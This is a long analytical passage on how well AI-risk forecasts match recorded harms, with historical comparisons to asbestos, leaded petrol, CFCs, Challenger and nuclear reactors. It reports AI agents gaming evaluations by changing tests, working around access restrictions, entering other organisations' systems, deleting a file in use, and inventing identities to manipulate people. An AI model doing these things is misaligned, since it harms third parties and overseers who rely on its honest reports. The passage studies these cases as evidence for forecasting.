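The figures for 2100 are close to those from the two sides of the 2022 tournament, where superforecasters gave 2.13% and AI experts gave 12%. Different expectations about the speed of progress can't fully explain the tournament's gap, because participants stayed far apart when they all assumed AGI by 2070. Asking people about contrasting scenarios may also encourage them to give contrasting answers. Still, the panel's experts treat the speed of progress as a major source of danger, and the mathematical results of autumn 2026 make the figures for slow progress harder to rely on.

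Superforecasters usually gave AI disasters lower odds than experts did, but they gave smaller disasters higher odds. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave 62%, and the public 35%. So superforecasters disagree with worried experts about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity or everyone, and the disagreement doesn't simply come from a tendency to play AI down.

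These answers also provide a check on the Delphi study. The panel's experts gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it ever happens by 2050, will happen by 2031. Combining the medians gives

0.62 × 0.25 ≈ 16%

This figure is rough, because medians don't multiply exactly. It is still lower than the 21.5% that the Delphi experts gave to catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone, even though LEAP's threshold was 50 deaths and the Delphi threshold was over a million. LEAP asked about a single event, while the Delphi experts could also count damage to democracy or privacy, and a few very high answers affect medians less than averages. These differences could explain some of the gap, but the Delphi percentages still seem to reflect a particular format and panel, and a government shouldn't treat them as the settled view of experts.

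### Forecasting AI-enabled epidemics

Forecasters can be more useful when they break a danger into a condition that someone can test soon and an estimate of what follows from it. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters whether large language models could help people cause epidemics, and published the results on 1 July 2025 as *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*. The respondents thought that recent AI capabilities could make a human-caused epidemic two to five times as likely.

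A multiple like this means little without the starting risk. If the yearly chance of such an epidemic were 1 in 1,000, a fivefold increase would raise it to 1 in 200, but if it were 1 in a million, the same increase would raise it to 1 in 200,000. The multiple is also hard to check, because deliberate and accidental epidemics are too rare for a few years of data to show whether the rate has doubled.

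The forecasts of AI's abilities were easier to check, and one was badly wrong. Most of the experts had said that AI wouldn't cross a critical threshold until 2030, but it did so in early 2025. An expert who had expected the danger to arrive after 2030 now had to treat it as present, even if their beliefs about biology hadn't changed.

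## Predicted AI harms compared with recorded ones

Researchers can check a forecast of AI's abilities by testing an AI system, but to check a prediction of harm, they need a record of the harm AI has done. The best-known records consist of news reports. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared one such record with the harms that developers and researchers had warned about.

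The developers' warnings came from model cards, which people write to describe the models they share on the website Hugging Face and those models' limits. In July 2024 the site had 461,181 model cards. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and 52,983 of those still contained the blank template. The team found 37,401 mentions of risk in the remaining sections. It took researchers' warnings from *The AI risk repository* (2024), an MIT collection of 967 risks from 43 published frameworks. The harms came from the AI Incident Database, where volunteers group news reports of AI failures by incident. It held 869 incidents in January 2025.

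| Kind of harm | Developers' warnings | Researchers' warnings | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, toxic content and technical failures | 81% | 40% | 51% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

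Bias and toxic content made up over 44% of developers' warnings but 27% of recorded incidents. Technical failures made up 37% of warnings and 24% of incidents.

Experts' warnings mention malicious use less often than the record does, which Rao and colleagues call a blind spot. But when researchers mention inequality or environmental damage more often than the record does, the team calls the researchers forward-looking, because such harms build up slowly and seldom make the news. That is a good reason, but it also weakens the claim about blind spots, since a record based on news will contain too much of whatever makes news.

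A risk's share of a list isn't a forecast of how common the harm will be, either. A developer has little reason to mention unemployment on a translation model's card, or to warn about fraud, since the warning won't help people who plan to commit it. The shares also depend on each other. If 27 of 100 incidents involve bias and 100 new scams are added to the list, the share for bias halves even though the number of bias incidents hasn't changed.

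The smallest percentages are the least reliable. The team used a language model to sort the incidents into categories. On the MIT list, which people had sorted by hand, the model chose the same category as they did 83% of the time. A similar error rate would put about 148 of the 869 incidents in the wrong category, and the 2% for overreliance is only about 17 incidents.

### What gets into an incident record

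An incident usually reaches a news-based database only if it happened at a particular time, somebody noticed that AI was involved, and a journalist thought it worth a story. One early entry concerns a warehouse robot that injured workers by rupturing a can of bear spray, where the cause of the injuries was obvious. But a job applicant whom a program has unfairly marked down sees only a rejection, and the unfairness may not show until somebody compares thousands of applications.

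Suppose deepfake scams and unfair hiring software each harm 1,000 people equally badly. If 20% of the scams reach the news but only 1% of the unfair rejections do, the record will contain 200 scams and 10 rejections. Anyone who trusts the record will think scams cause about 95% of the harm.

Slow harms are even harder to record. If AI lowered the pay of a million illustrators by 1%, the drop would have no specific date, and hardly any of them could prove that AI caused it.

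Sudden harms can stay out of the record for months too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. One happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August because its first search missed some transcripts. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Few organisations could search on that scale, and a company that finds an incident may not disclose it promptly. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, writes that OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and that the company seems to have known for many months before disclosing it.

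Other ways of collecting incidents find different kinds of cases. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 reports of misbehaving AI agents, mostly from places where programmers post complaints. A language model rated 79% of them as negligible or minor, and 3.4% as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and people who had no trouble had no reason to post. But few of these cases would have interested a newspaper, so the Incident Database would have missed most of them.

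### When an empty record is evidence

Suppose you give some danger a 10% chance of being real, and the record contains no case of it. How far your estimate should fall depends on q, the chance that a real danger would have produced a recorded case by now:

P(real | no cases) = 0.1 × (1 − q) / (0.1 × (1 − q) + 0.9)

If q is 90%, your estimate should fall to 1.1%. If q is 1%, it should fall only to 9.9%.

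If lending software that banks have used for ten years under regular audits had a fault, incident records would probably show it by now, so an empty record is reassuring. There is almost no chance of recording an AI's permanent escape from human control until somebody builds an AI capable of it, so incident records can't refute that risk yet. They don't support it either, and someone who guessed the risk was 10% still has only a guess. People who fear such an AI should also be willing to say which abilities would make an escape likely to show up in the records, because otherwise no record could ever count against their view.

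### Machines that exploit badly set goals

In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who give a machine a purpose had better be sure it is the purpose they really want. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues discussed one form of this problem, "reward hacking", in which a system scores well without doing what its makers intended. They imagined a cleaning robot that switches off its vision so that it sees no mess. That December, OpenAI described a program that had learned to collect points in a boat-racing game by going in circles, without ever finishing the race.

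The problem later appeared in general-purpose systems. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that researchers have long known AI systems find loopholes in their tasks. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) reported that the newest models were doing so in increasingly sophisticated ways, for example by changing the tests that scored their work. A year later, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it had found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) adds that agents sometimes cheat even when their instructions forbid it.

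By December 2026, cheating rates varied widely between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by the security company Gray Swan, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The share was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent supposed to free up storage space deleted a file another team was still using.

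These rates come from Gray Swan's own scenarios, and agents may cheat more or less often in ordinary work. If the 0.8% rate held there, agents doing a million tasks a day would cheat on 8,000 of them. But the differences between models suggest that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating.

Some of this behaviour has affected real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes Claude working around access restrictions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, and submitting a sensitive form when it shouldn't have. Anthropic calls the real-world impact minimal. Machines have therefore failed in the way Wiener warned they would, though the catastrophic version of this risk is still only a prediction.

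### Cyberattacks that came late

In February 2018 Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and colleagues published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which looked about five years ahead. They expected AI to make cyberattacks cheaper, so that more people could attack more targets, and to make new kinds of attack possible. The public examples of AI-assisted hacking at the time came from security researchers' experiments, but Brundage and his colleagues thought real attacks would follow soon.

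When the five years ended in 2023, criminals had begun to use AI, but someone checking the record could reasonably have concluded that the report had exaggerated. The wave of attacks came later. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that on 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

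The NCSC's account fits one half of the 2018 forecast much better than the other. AI has made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the agency says attackers are exploiting no new weaknesses and their agents' tools give a typical attacker no new capability. "A marked rise" isn't a number, so nobody can use it to work out how large a rise the 2018 report should have predicted.

A reassuring record can also go out of date quickly. Three weeks before that announcement, the NCSC's chief executive warned of an "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that software companies were finding and fixing far more flaws than before, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks exploiting them. The experts and the agency may have been counting slightly different things,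 but attackers had apparently been increasing their use of AI for about two months before the agency announced it.

Someone who dropped the prediction in 2023 because its deadline had passed would have missed a warning. That doesn't mean every late prediction will come true. A forecaster who can always move the deadline can never be proved wrong, so the delay should still count against the accuracy of the 2018 report's timing.

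### Election deepfakes

Brundage and colleagues also warned that people would use convincing fake recordings of politicians to manipulate the public. In January 2024, automated phone calls imitating President Joe Biden's voice told Democrats in New Hampshire not to vote in the state's primary. Rao and colleagues mention a fake video in which US Congressman Rob Wittman appeared to endorse military support for a Taiwanese political party before Taiwan's 2024 election.

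People disagree about how much difference such fakes make. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes in December 2024 and found that half weren't meant to deceive anyone. They argued that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI, for example by editing a real video. If so, the difficulty of making fakes had hardly limited election deception before AI. Fraudsters also seem to have found more use for AI than propagandists have. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up 15% of incidents in the Incident Database, compared with 7% for disinformation, surveillance and large-scale influence combined.

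But counting deepfakes doesn't measure their effect on votes. Suppose that 5 million people vote and the winner leads by 10,000. A fake recording could have decided that election by persuading 5,001 people, about 0.1% of voters, to switch to the winner. A poll of 1,000 people couldn't detect this, because its margin of error is about three percentage points, thirty times the size of the shift. The evidence therefore counts against the fear that deepfakes would swamp elections, but it can't show that they have never decided a close one. People who think they have would need evidence from a particular election, because the fact that polls could miss such an effect doesn't show that it happened.

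### A test set in 2022

Picking predictions one at a time makes it easy to choose the ones that suit an argument. A list that somebody made in advance is fairer. Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues (2022), in *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*, a paper written mostly by DeepMind researchers, listed 21 risks and labelled each one "observed" or "anticipated". It included an anticipated risk only if it seemed likely enough to deserve attention, and predicted that more of these risks would become observed over time. Here is where eight of them stand:

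| Anticipated in 2022 | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Help with cyberattacks | Observed | The NCSC's "marked rise" in autumn 2026 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Observed | 15% of incidents by January 2025, though this includes other kinds of AI, such as fake video |
| Overreliance on human-like chatbots | Partly observed | In 2023 a US court fined lawyers who had relied on ChatGPT and cited cases it had invented, though its human-like manner may not be why they trusted it |
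| Deceiving people to reach a goal | Observed in testing | Agents invented human identities and used them to manipulate people during an AISI security test |
| Inferring private facts about people | Shown in experiments | In 2023 researchers used language models to infer Reddit users' location, income and sex from their posts |
| Surveillance and censorship | Unclear | The Incident Database figures combine surveillance with disinformation |
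| Getting users to reveal private information | Unclear | People tell human-like chatbots more, but resulting harm is hard to trace |
| Undermining creative work | Disputed | Any loss is gradual and has many possible causes |

Four of the eight predicted harms have happened in some form, one of them only in testing, and experiments have shown that a fifth is possible. The three unclear or disputed ones are mostly slow or hidden harms, which are often missing from incident records. So this list does not support the idea that the risks researchers anticipate usually don't occur.

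The test was fairly easy to pass, though. The 2022 paper set no deadlines and didn't specify how much harm to expect, so its predictions were hard to refute. It also didn't require a real victim to count a harm as "observed". It counted dangerous medical advice as observed partly because a chatbot had told a fictitious patient to commit suicide in a test by medical practitioners.

The list also left out the risks that people argue about most. An earlier version, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), excluded risks that required superintelligence or capabilities several years away. Success with near-term predictions is weak evidence about those risks. Neither version has a category for an AI agent that breaks into an outside organisation's computers while trying to finish a task, because the language models of the time mostly produced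 text. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues had warned in 2021 that they would probably miss risks that only time would reveal.

### From small cases to catastrophes

There are now thousands of small cases of AI misbehaviour and no catastrophic ones, so people have to decide what the small ones mean. The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, expresses the concern that a system that cheats on these tasks may also cheat when the stakes are high.

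*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes training models on examples of nearly harmless cheating. The models then also cheated in situations where cheating required causing serious harm and avoiding human oversight. This shows that cheating can spread from mild cases to serious ones, though the researchers had deliberately trained the models to cheat.

The other kind didn't involve training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the instructions said that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. On a new problem with no teammates' work to copy, the cheating rate was 70% among agents that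 had seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that hadn't. Agents that rarely cheat alone can therefore cheat most of the time in a group, so a rate of 0.8% in one company's tests may not hold elsewhere.

A sceptic could read these incidents as software faults that people make sound sinister by describing them as rebellion. Moody calls talk of agents "going rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism, although the same article treats the incidents as worrying. Human error played a large part in Anthropic's four security cases. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but somebody had mistakenly connected the test to the real internet. A sceptic could also point out that the models with the lowest cheating rates are among the newest, and that most of the damage users reported was small or easy to repair.

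Both readings are partly right because a catastrophe needs more than misbehaviour. The small cases show that training can produce systems that pursue something other than what their makers wanted, sometimes despite instructions. They don't show that such a system would seek power or could keep working against people trying to stop it. Somebody noticed nearly every recorded case, so the record is a poor guide to how often misbehaviour goes undetected.

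Carlsmith's six-step estimate gives a rough idea of how much the small cases should matter. They are mainly evidence about the third step, that making AI safe is much harder than making it look safe enough to use, which Carlsmith put at 40%. If the cheating results persuaded someone to raise this to 60%, the total chance of catastrophe would rise from 5.1% to 7.7%. Raising the step to 100% would bring the total to only 12.8%, unless the same evidence also changed the later steps. Someone who thought the low rates of the newest models showed that safety was fairly easy might cut the step to 10%, which would still leave a total of 1.3%.

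## Early warnings about past technologies and the reasoning behind them

People have used asbestos, lead and nuclear power for long enough to learn which early warnings about them were right. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) collects the histories of 14 hazards. The agency asked specialists to date the first warnings about each hazard and describe how people responded. A second volume (2013) adds more cases, including leaded petrol.

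These cases, most of them missed warnings, were chosen because harm followed, which is also why the Challenger disaster and the big reactor accidents are famous. They can show how people reasoned when they were right to worry, but not how often such reasoning is right, since people who raise false alarms may argue in the same ways. Hindsight also makes early warnings look more important than they did at the time. Anyone who knows that asbestos kills can search a century of old reports for the first sentence against it, but readers then saw that sentence among thousands of others.

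### Asbestos

By the late 1890s manufacturers were making over 100 products from asbestos, a fibrous mineral that resists fire. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that its dust was harming workers. Deane was not a doctor, but Gee and Greenberg write in *Asbestos* that the women inspectors' discussion of disease was worthy of a medical scientist.

Deane's argument combined a mechanism with observed injuries. The government's medical inspector had examined asbestos dust under a microscope and seen jagged particles, like broken glass. Inspectors also knew of workers in dusty trades whose doctors attributed their lung and airway damage to the work. Deane concluded that asbestos dust was injurious when it hung in the air of a workroom, "as might have been expected".

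She also saw why the harm would be hard to prove. Every unhealthy trade has some old workers who seem to thrive on it, because they are the ones who survived. Only reliable comparisons of death rates would be convincing, and inspectors had neither the time nor the opportunity to collect them for a single factory.

Suppose the dust in a factory makes 40 of 100 new workers too ill to continue. A visitor twenty years later meets only the other 60, all healthy, and may conclude that the dust is harmless. Gee and Greenberg call this the "pensioners' party fallacy". When Gee visited British asbestos plants in the 1980s, workers cited the healthy pensioners who came to the annual party as proof that the risk was low.

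In 1899 a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a 33-year-old asbestos worker with lung disease. The man said that he was the only survivor of ten people from his workroom, and that the others had died at about thirty. Even if each of the nine had a 20% chance of dying young from ordinary causes, the chance that all nine would do so was

0.2⁹ ≈ 1 in 2 million

One man's memory is weak evidence, and tuberculosis could have spread through the room and killed several of the nine, which would make the deaths much less of a coincidence. But somebody could have tried to trace them. Murray described the case to a government inquiry into industrial diseases in 1906, and nobody checked it. He also said that factories were by then taking considerable trouble to keep workers from breathing the dust, so the disease was less likely than before. The inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes. That same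 year, a French factory inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work, and officials largely ignored that too.

Historians disagree about whether the authorities were negligent. Bartrip (1998), in *Too little, too late*, points out that the women inspectors wrote fewer than six lines about asbestos in a 536-page volume in 1899. The 1898 report had named it as only one of four dusty trades. Leading books on occupational disease hardly mentioned it, doctors easily confused asbestos disease with tuberculosis, and the British industry employed only 3,762 people in 1921. After doctors published clearer cases in the 1920s, the government investigated in 1928 and introduced regulations in 1931.

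Bartrip is right that nobody in 1898 had enough evidence to justify a ban. But Deane's report and Murray's patient were reason enough to take the much smaller step of finding out what had happened to the workers, and the industry's small size would have made that easier. By 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada had seen enough to refuse cover to asbestos workers.

When the British government finally studied 363 workers, it found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 66% of those who had done the job for 20 years or more and in none of those who had done it for less than four years. The study probably underestimated the disease because it left out people who had already quit due to illness, a bias Deane had described thirty years earlier.

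Others kept repeating Murray's point about cleaner factories. Asbestos diseases take 10 to 40 years to appear, so today's patients are ill from dust they breathed decades ago, and an employer can always reply that conditions have improved since. That may be true, but nobody can test it for another few decades. In 1965 researchers who had studied workers at a British factory suggested that the special dangers to life there might have been "completely eliminated". By then other researchers had linked asbestos to lung cancer and to mesothelioma, a cancer that can appear about 40 years after only a few months of exposure.

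Defenders of asbestos also pointed to its benefits. In 1967 the medical journal The Lancet argued that asbestos could save more lives than it could possibly endanger. Gee and Greenberg call this a gross underestimate of the harm. By the mid-1990s, asbestos cancers were killing about 3,000 people a year in Britain. A British ban on all asbestos took effect in 1999, a century after Deane's report. One Dutch estimate is that banning asbestos in the Netherlands in 1965, instead of 1993, would have spared about 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims.

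### Leaded petrol

Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In December 1921 researchers at General Motors found that adding a little tetraethyl lead to fuel stopped engines from "knocking", which happens when fuel ignites too early. In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service of "a serious menace to the public health" from the additive.

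*A 'Gift of God'*, by Rosner and Markowitz, describes Clark's reasons. People making the additive had already suffered serious lead poisoning, and Clark expected car exhaust to leave lead oxide dust hanging near the ground in busy streets. One health official wanted experiments. The director of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year and that ordinary use should show whether the fuel was dangerous, which amounted to testing it on the public.

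The Public Health Service asked the industry about the danger of leaded gasoline. Thomas Midgley, who led the General Motors research, replied that the company had considered the question very seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". He still predicted that the average street would have too little lead to detect.

Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923. In October 1924, at a New Jersey plant that processed the additive, tetraethyl lead, 5 of the 49 workers died and another 35 had severe symptoms such as tremors and hallucinations. The companies blamed the workers' carelessness, and argued that drivers were safe because petrol contained so little of the additive. The second argument had some merit, because deaths from the concentrated chemical don't show that small amounts in exhaust are harmful. Testing it required finding out how much lead people would breathe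 in the street and what it would do to them over many years.

The day after the fifth death, the US Bureau of Mines released animal experiments that seemed to show that leaded gasoline was safe. General Motors had funded the work, and the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the lead additive, had a contractual right to approve the results before publication. *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005) reports that Alice Hamilton, a Harvard expert on industrial poisons, objected that the bureau had kept the cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust build up as it would in a street.

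### Who had to prove what

At a conference in Washington in May 1925, health experts such as David Edsall, the dean of Harvard Medical School, argued that the makers of leaded petrol should have to show that it was safe. The industry's toxicologist, Robert Kehoe, promised that the companies would stop selling it if anybody showed an actual hazard, but insisted that they shouldn't give up something so useful because of opinions. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, recount that Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official who was also a paid consultant to Ethyl, thought 27 months of public use should have been long enough for poisonings to come to light.

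Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, calculated that someone who spent ten hours in heavy traffic would breathe in about half a milligram of lead, half the daily dose that would almost certainly cause poisoning. Henderson's team had already measured carbon monoxide in city streets, and could estimate how much lead a car would release with each litre of that gas, assuming that all the lead came out of the exhaust.

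An expert committee then studied 252 drivers, garage staff and factory workers for seven months. It based its estimate of public exposure on an Ethyl laboratory test in which 70% of the lead seemed to stay in the engine and half of the rest ended up in the oil. At that rate, a car burning 500 gallons a year, with 2 grams of lead in each, would collect 700 grams of lead in its engine every year, or 7 kilograms in ten years. Engines didn't fill up with lead, so most of it had to come out eventually.

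In January 1926 the Surgeon General's committee found "no good grounds" for a ban on leaded gasoline, but warned that wider use and longer exposure might change that conclusion, and asked for the research to continue. The Public Health Service never did that research. Needleman and Gee write that for the next 40 years General Motors and Ethyl conducted and paid for all the studies of the lead additive.

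Kehoe, who ran much of this work, compared workers who handled tetraethyl lead with others in the same plant. The others had lead in their bodies too, so he took some lead in the body to be normal and harmless. When critics objected that everyone in the plant had breathed the fumes, he tested farmers in a remote Mexican village and found lead again. But the farmers had also absorbed lead from human activity. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Kehoe had mistaken typical levels for natural ones. Patterson and colleagues put modern people's lead levels at about 600 times those of their pre-industrial ancestors.

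The poisoning counts Hayhurst had suggested could never have revealed the main harm. In 1979 Herbert Needleman and colleagues measured the lead in children's milk teeth and linked higher levels to lower intelligence. The average loss was 5 IQ points, which no doctor could notice in a single child. But if scores follow the usual bell curve, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, a 5-point drop in the average raises the share of children below 70 from 2.3% to 4.8% and cuts the share above 130 from 2.3% to 1.0%.

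The companies had also exaggerated the cost of doing without lead. Midgley told chemists in 1925 that nothing else known to science could replace lead, but Kovarik found that Midgley had earlier described alcohol as an anti-knock fuel. In 1921 Midgley had used petrol mixed with 30% alcohol to drive to an engineers' meeting. He expected alcohol to cost two dollars a gallon if made from farm waste, but two dozen other industrial countries were already using alternative additives, mostly alcohol. The precaution's cost, C, was therefore lower than the companies claimed, so under the C/L rule a smaller probability of harm would have justified it.

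*Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* reports that Henderson predicted in April 1925 that poisoning would develop so insidiously that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. The US government ordered a phased reduction in 1973, 51 years after Clark's letter. Between 1976 and 1980, lead use in petrol fell by half, and the average American's blood lead level fell by 37%. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* reports that every country has now removed lead from petrol for cars, and estimates that leaded petrol harmed the intelligence and behaviour of millions of children.

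### CFCs

Midgley also helped invent chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and later in spray cans. CFCs seemed exceptionally safe because they don't burn, aren't poisonous and hardly react with anything. When James Lovelock found traces of them throughout the atmosphere in the early 1970s, he saw no conceivable hazard.

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, asked what would eventually happen to these gases. Because almost nothing near the ground breaks CFCs down, they would drift up to the stratosphere, the layer that contains most of the world's ozone. Strong ultraviolet light there would split off chlorine atoms, which would then destroy ozone in two steps:

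Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can react with ozone again, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer, so losing it would harm people. CFCs could reach the ozone layer because they were so stable, which was also why they were safe to use in a kitchen.

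Nobody had yet measured any ozone loss from CFCs. Manufacturers called the danger an unproven theory, and DuPont, the largest of them, promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs were a hazard to health. Kehoe had made much the same promise about lead. But other scientists could check Molina and Rowland's steps without waiting for the harm. Within a few years they found that the stratosphere contained chlorine monoxide (ClO), which the first reaction produces.

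The United States banned CFCs as aerosol propellants in 1978, only four years after the warning, according to the chronology in *Ozone and CFC's*. This precaution was cheap because manufacturers could use other propellants or sell pump sprays. Replacing CFCs in refrigeration was harder, and for several years the case for doing so seemed to weaken. The US National Academy of Sciences cut its estimate of the eventual global ozone loss from about 16% in 1979 to between 2% and 4% in 1984.

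In 1985 Joe Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by more than a third. Molina and Rowland had correctly warned that chlorofluorocarbons would deplete ozone, but no one had predicted a hole over Antarctica. Their chemistry left out reactions that release chlorine in a form that destroys ozone quickly. These reactions take place on the surfaces of icy clouds that form in the extreme cold of the polar winter. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low ozone values, but its software had flagged them as probable errors.

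Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, before scientists had settled what caused the ozone hole. *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* describes the treaty as an immediate global response to Molina and Rowland, although it came 13 years after their 1974 paper. Farman, in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, credited good fortune more than good judgement. That seems fair, since estimates of ozone loss had been falling when the hole appeared. But because of the 1974 warning, researchers already had a likely cause to investigate and governments had started negotiating, so they could agree on limits less than two and a half years after Farman reported the hole. In 2001 the European Environment Agency still expected thousands of extra skin cancers over the following 50 years.

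### Challenger

Unlike the people who warned about asbestos, lead and CFCs, NASA's staff estimated the probability of disaster. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote in an appendix to the official accident report that estimates of how often a shuttle would be lost ranged from about 1 in 100 flights, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 270 years and expected to lose only one.

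Shuttles had flown 24 times before that launch without a fatal accident. If the true risk was 1 in 100, the chance of such a clean record was

0.99²⁴ ≈ 79%

If the NASA managers were right that the risk of losing a shuttle was 1 in 100,000 per flight, the chance of 24 flights without a loss was almost 100%. The other, higher estimate also made a clean record likely, so the record gave hardly any reason to prefer one estimate to the other. Under a rough statistical guide called the rule of three, after n trials with no failures you can be about 95% sure only that the failure rate is below 3/n. For 24 flights, that is 1 in 8. To support the managers' figure in this way, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss.

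The managers also ignored the record of similar rockets in their estimate of 1 in 100,000. Feynman reported that a range safety officer had looked at nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets and found 121 failures, or about 1 in 24. Many were early flights of new designs, and NASA took more care with a crew aboard, so the officer thought 1 in 100 might be achievable. The managers' estimate would have required strong evidence that the shuttle was a thousand times safer than that. They argued partly that a vehicle carrying people had to be very reliable, but wanting a reliable shuttle was not evidence that they had built one.

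They also misread the damage from earlier flights. Rubber seals called O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the joints of the booster rockets, and engineers had found that the gas sometimes burned partway through the seals. On one flight it eroded a seal by a third of its radius. Some at NASA took this to mean that the seal had a safety factor of three, since the gas would have had to burn three times as far to get through. Feynman objected that the designers hadn't expected the seals to erode at all. Nobody understood what was causing the damage, so nobody could be sure that it would stop at a third next time.

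The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned that cold could stiffen the seals. Managers could point to damage on both warm and cool days, so temperature didn't seem to matter much. But that comparison left out the flights with no damage. The accident commission put them back in:

| Temperature at the joints | Flights | Flights with heat damage to the seals |
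|---|---|---|
| 63°F (17°C) or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F (19°C) or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature had made no difference, there was about a 1 in 300 chance that the four coldest shuttle flights would all be among the seven with damage. Challenger took off in air just above freezing, far colder than on any earlier flight.

NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, Challenger and then Columbia in 2003. That is about one loss in 68 flights, close to the engineers' estimate and nearly 1,500 times the managers'. Two accidents are too few to establish the rate precisely, and NASA changed the design after the first. But at the managers' rate, the chance of even one loss in 135 flights was only about 0.1%.

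### Nuclear reactors

In 1975 a team led by the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen published the Reactor Safety Study for the US government. They listed ways a reactor could lose its cooling, estimated how often each pump, valve and operator would fail, and combined the results. They concluded that a reactor's core would melt about once in every 20,000 years of operation.

By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years (one reactor running for ten years counts as ten). At Rasmussen's rate, the expected number of core melts was

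14,500 / 20,000 ≈ 0.7

Severe accidents had happened at three plants, Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986, and Fukushima in 2011, where three cores melted. That is one accident per 4,800 reactor-years or one melted core per 2,900, approximately. The estimate was therefore four to seven times too low, depending on whether you count accidents or melted cores. If the expected number of accidents had been 0.7, the chance of three or more would have been about 4%.

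This comparison isn't quite fair, because Rasmussen's team studied two American reactors, and Chernobyl had a very different Soviet design. American power reactors have run for over 4,000 reactor-years with one such accident. At Rasmussen's rate, the chance of at least one in that time was about 18%, so the American record alone is only weak evidence against the study. The comparison does count against applying the rate to reactors everywhere, as people often did when they called nuclear accidents practically impossible.

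The accidents also show what the calculation underestimated. If each of two backup generators fails once in 100 attempts, and the failures are independent, both will fail once in 10,000. Now suppose that once in 1,000 attempts a flood disables both. The chance of losing both is then

1/10,000 + 1/1,000 ≈ 1 in 900

At Fukushima, a tsunami disabled backup generators at several reactors. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 was an early warning of this kind of failure. A worker using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to cables, and the fire knocked out several safety systems at once. Rasmussen's team considered shared causes of failure, including that fire, but reviewers later criticised how the team had handled them.

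Operators' mistakes are also hard to include in such a sum, because people don't fail at random as a valve does. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. Because of misleading instruments, the operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same mistake in 1977, when the reactor was at low power and wasn't damaged, but nobody passed the lesson on to Three Mile Island in time.

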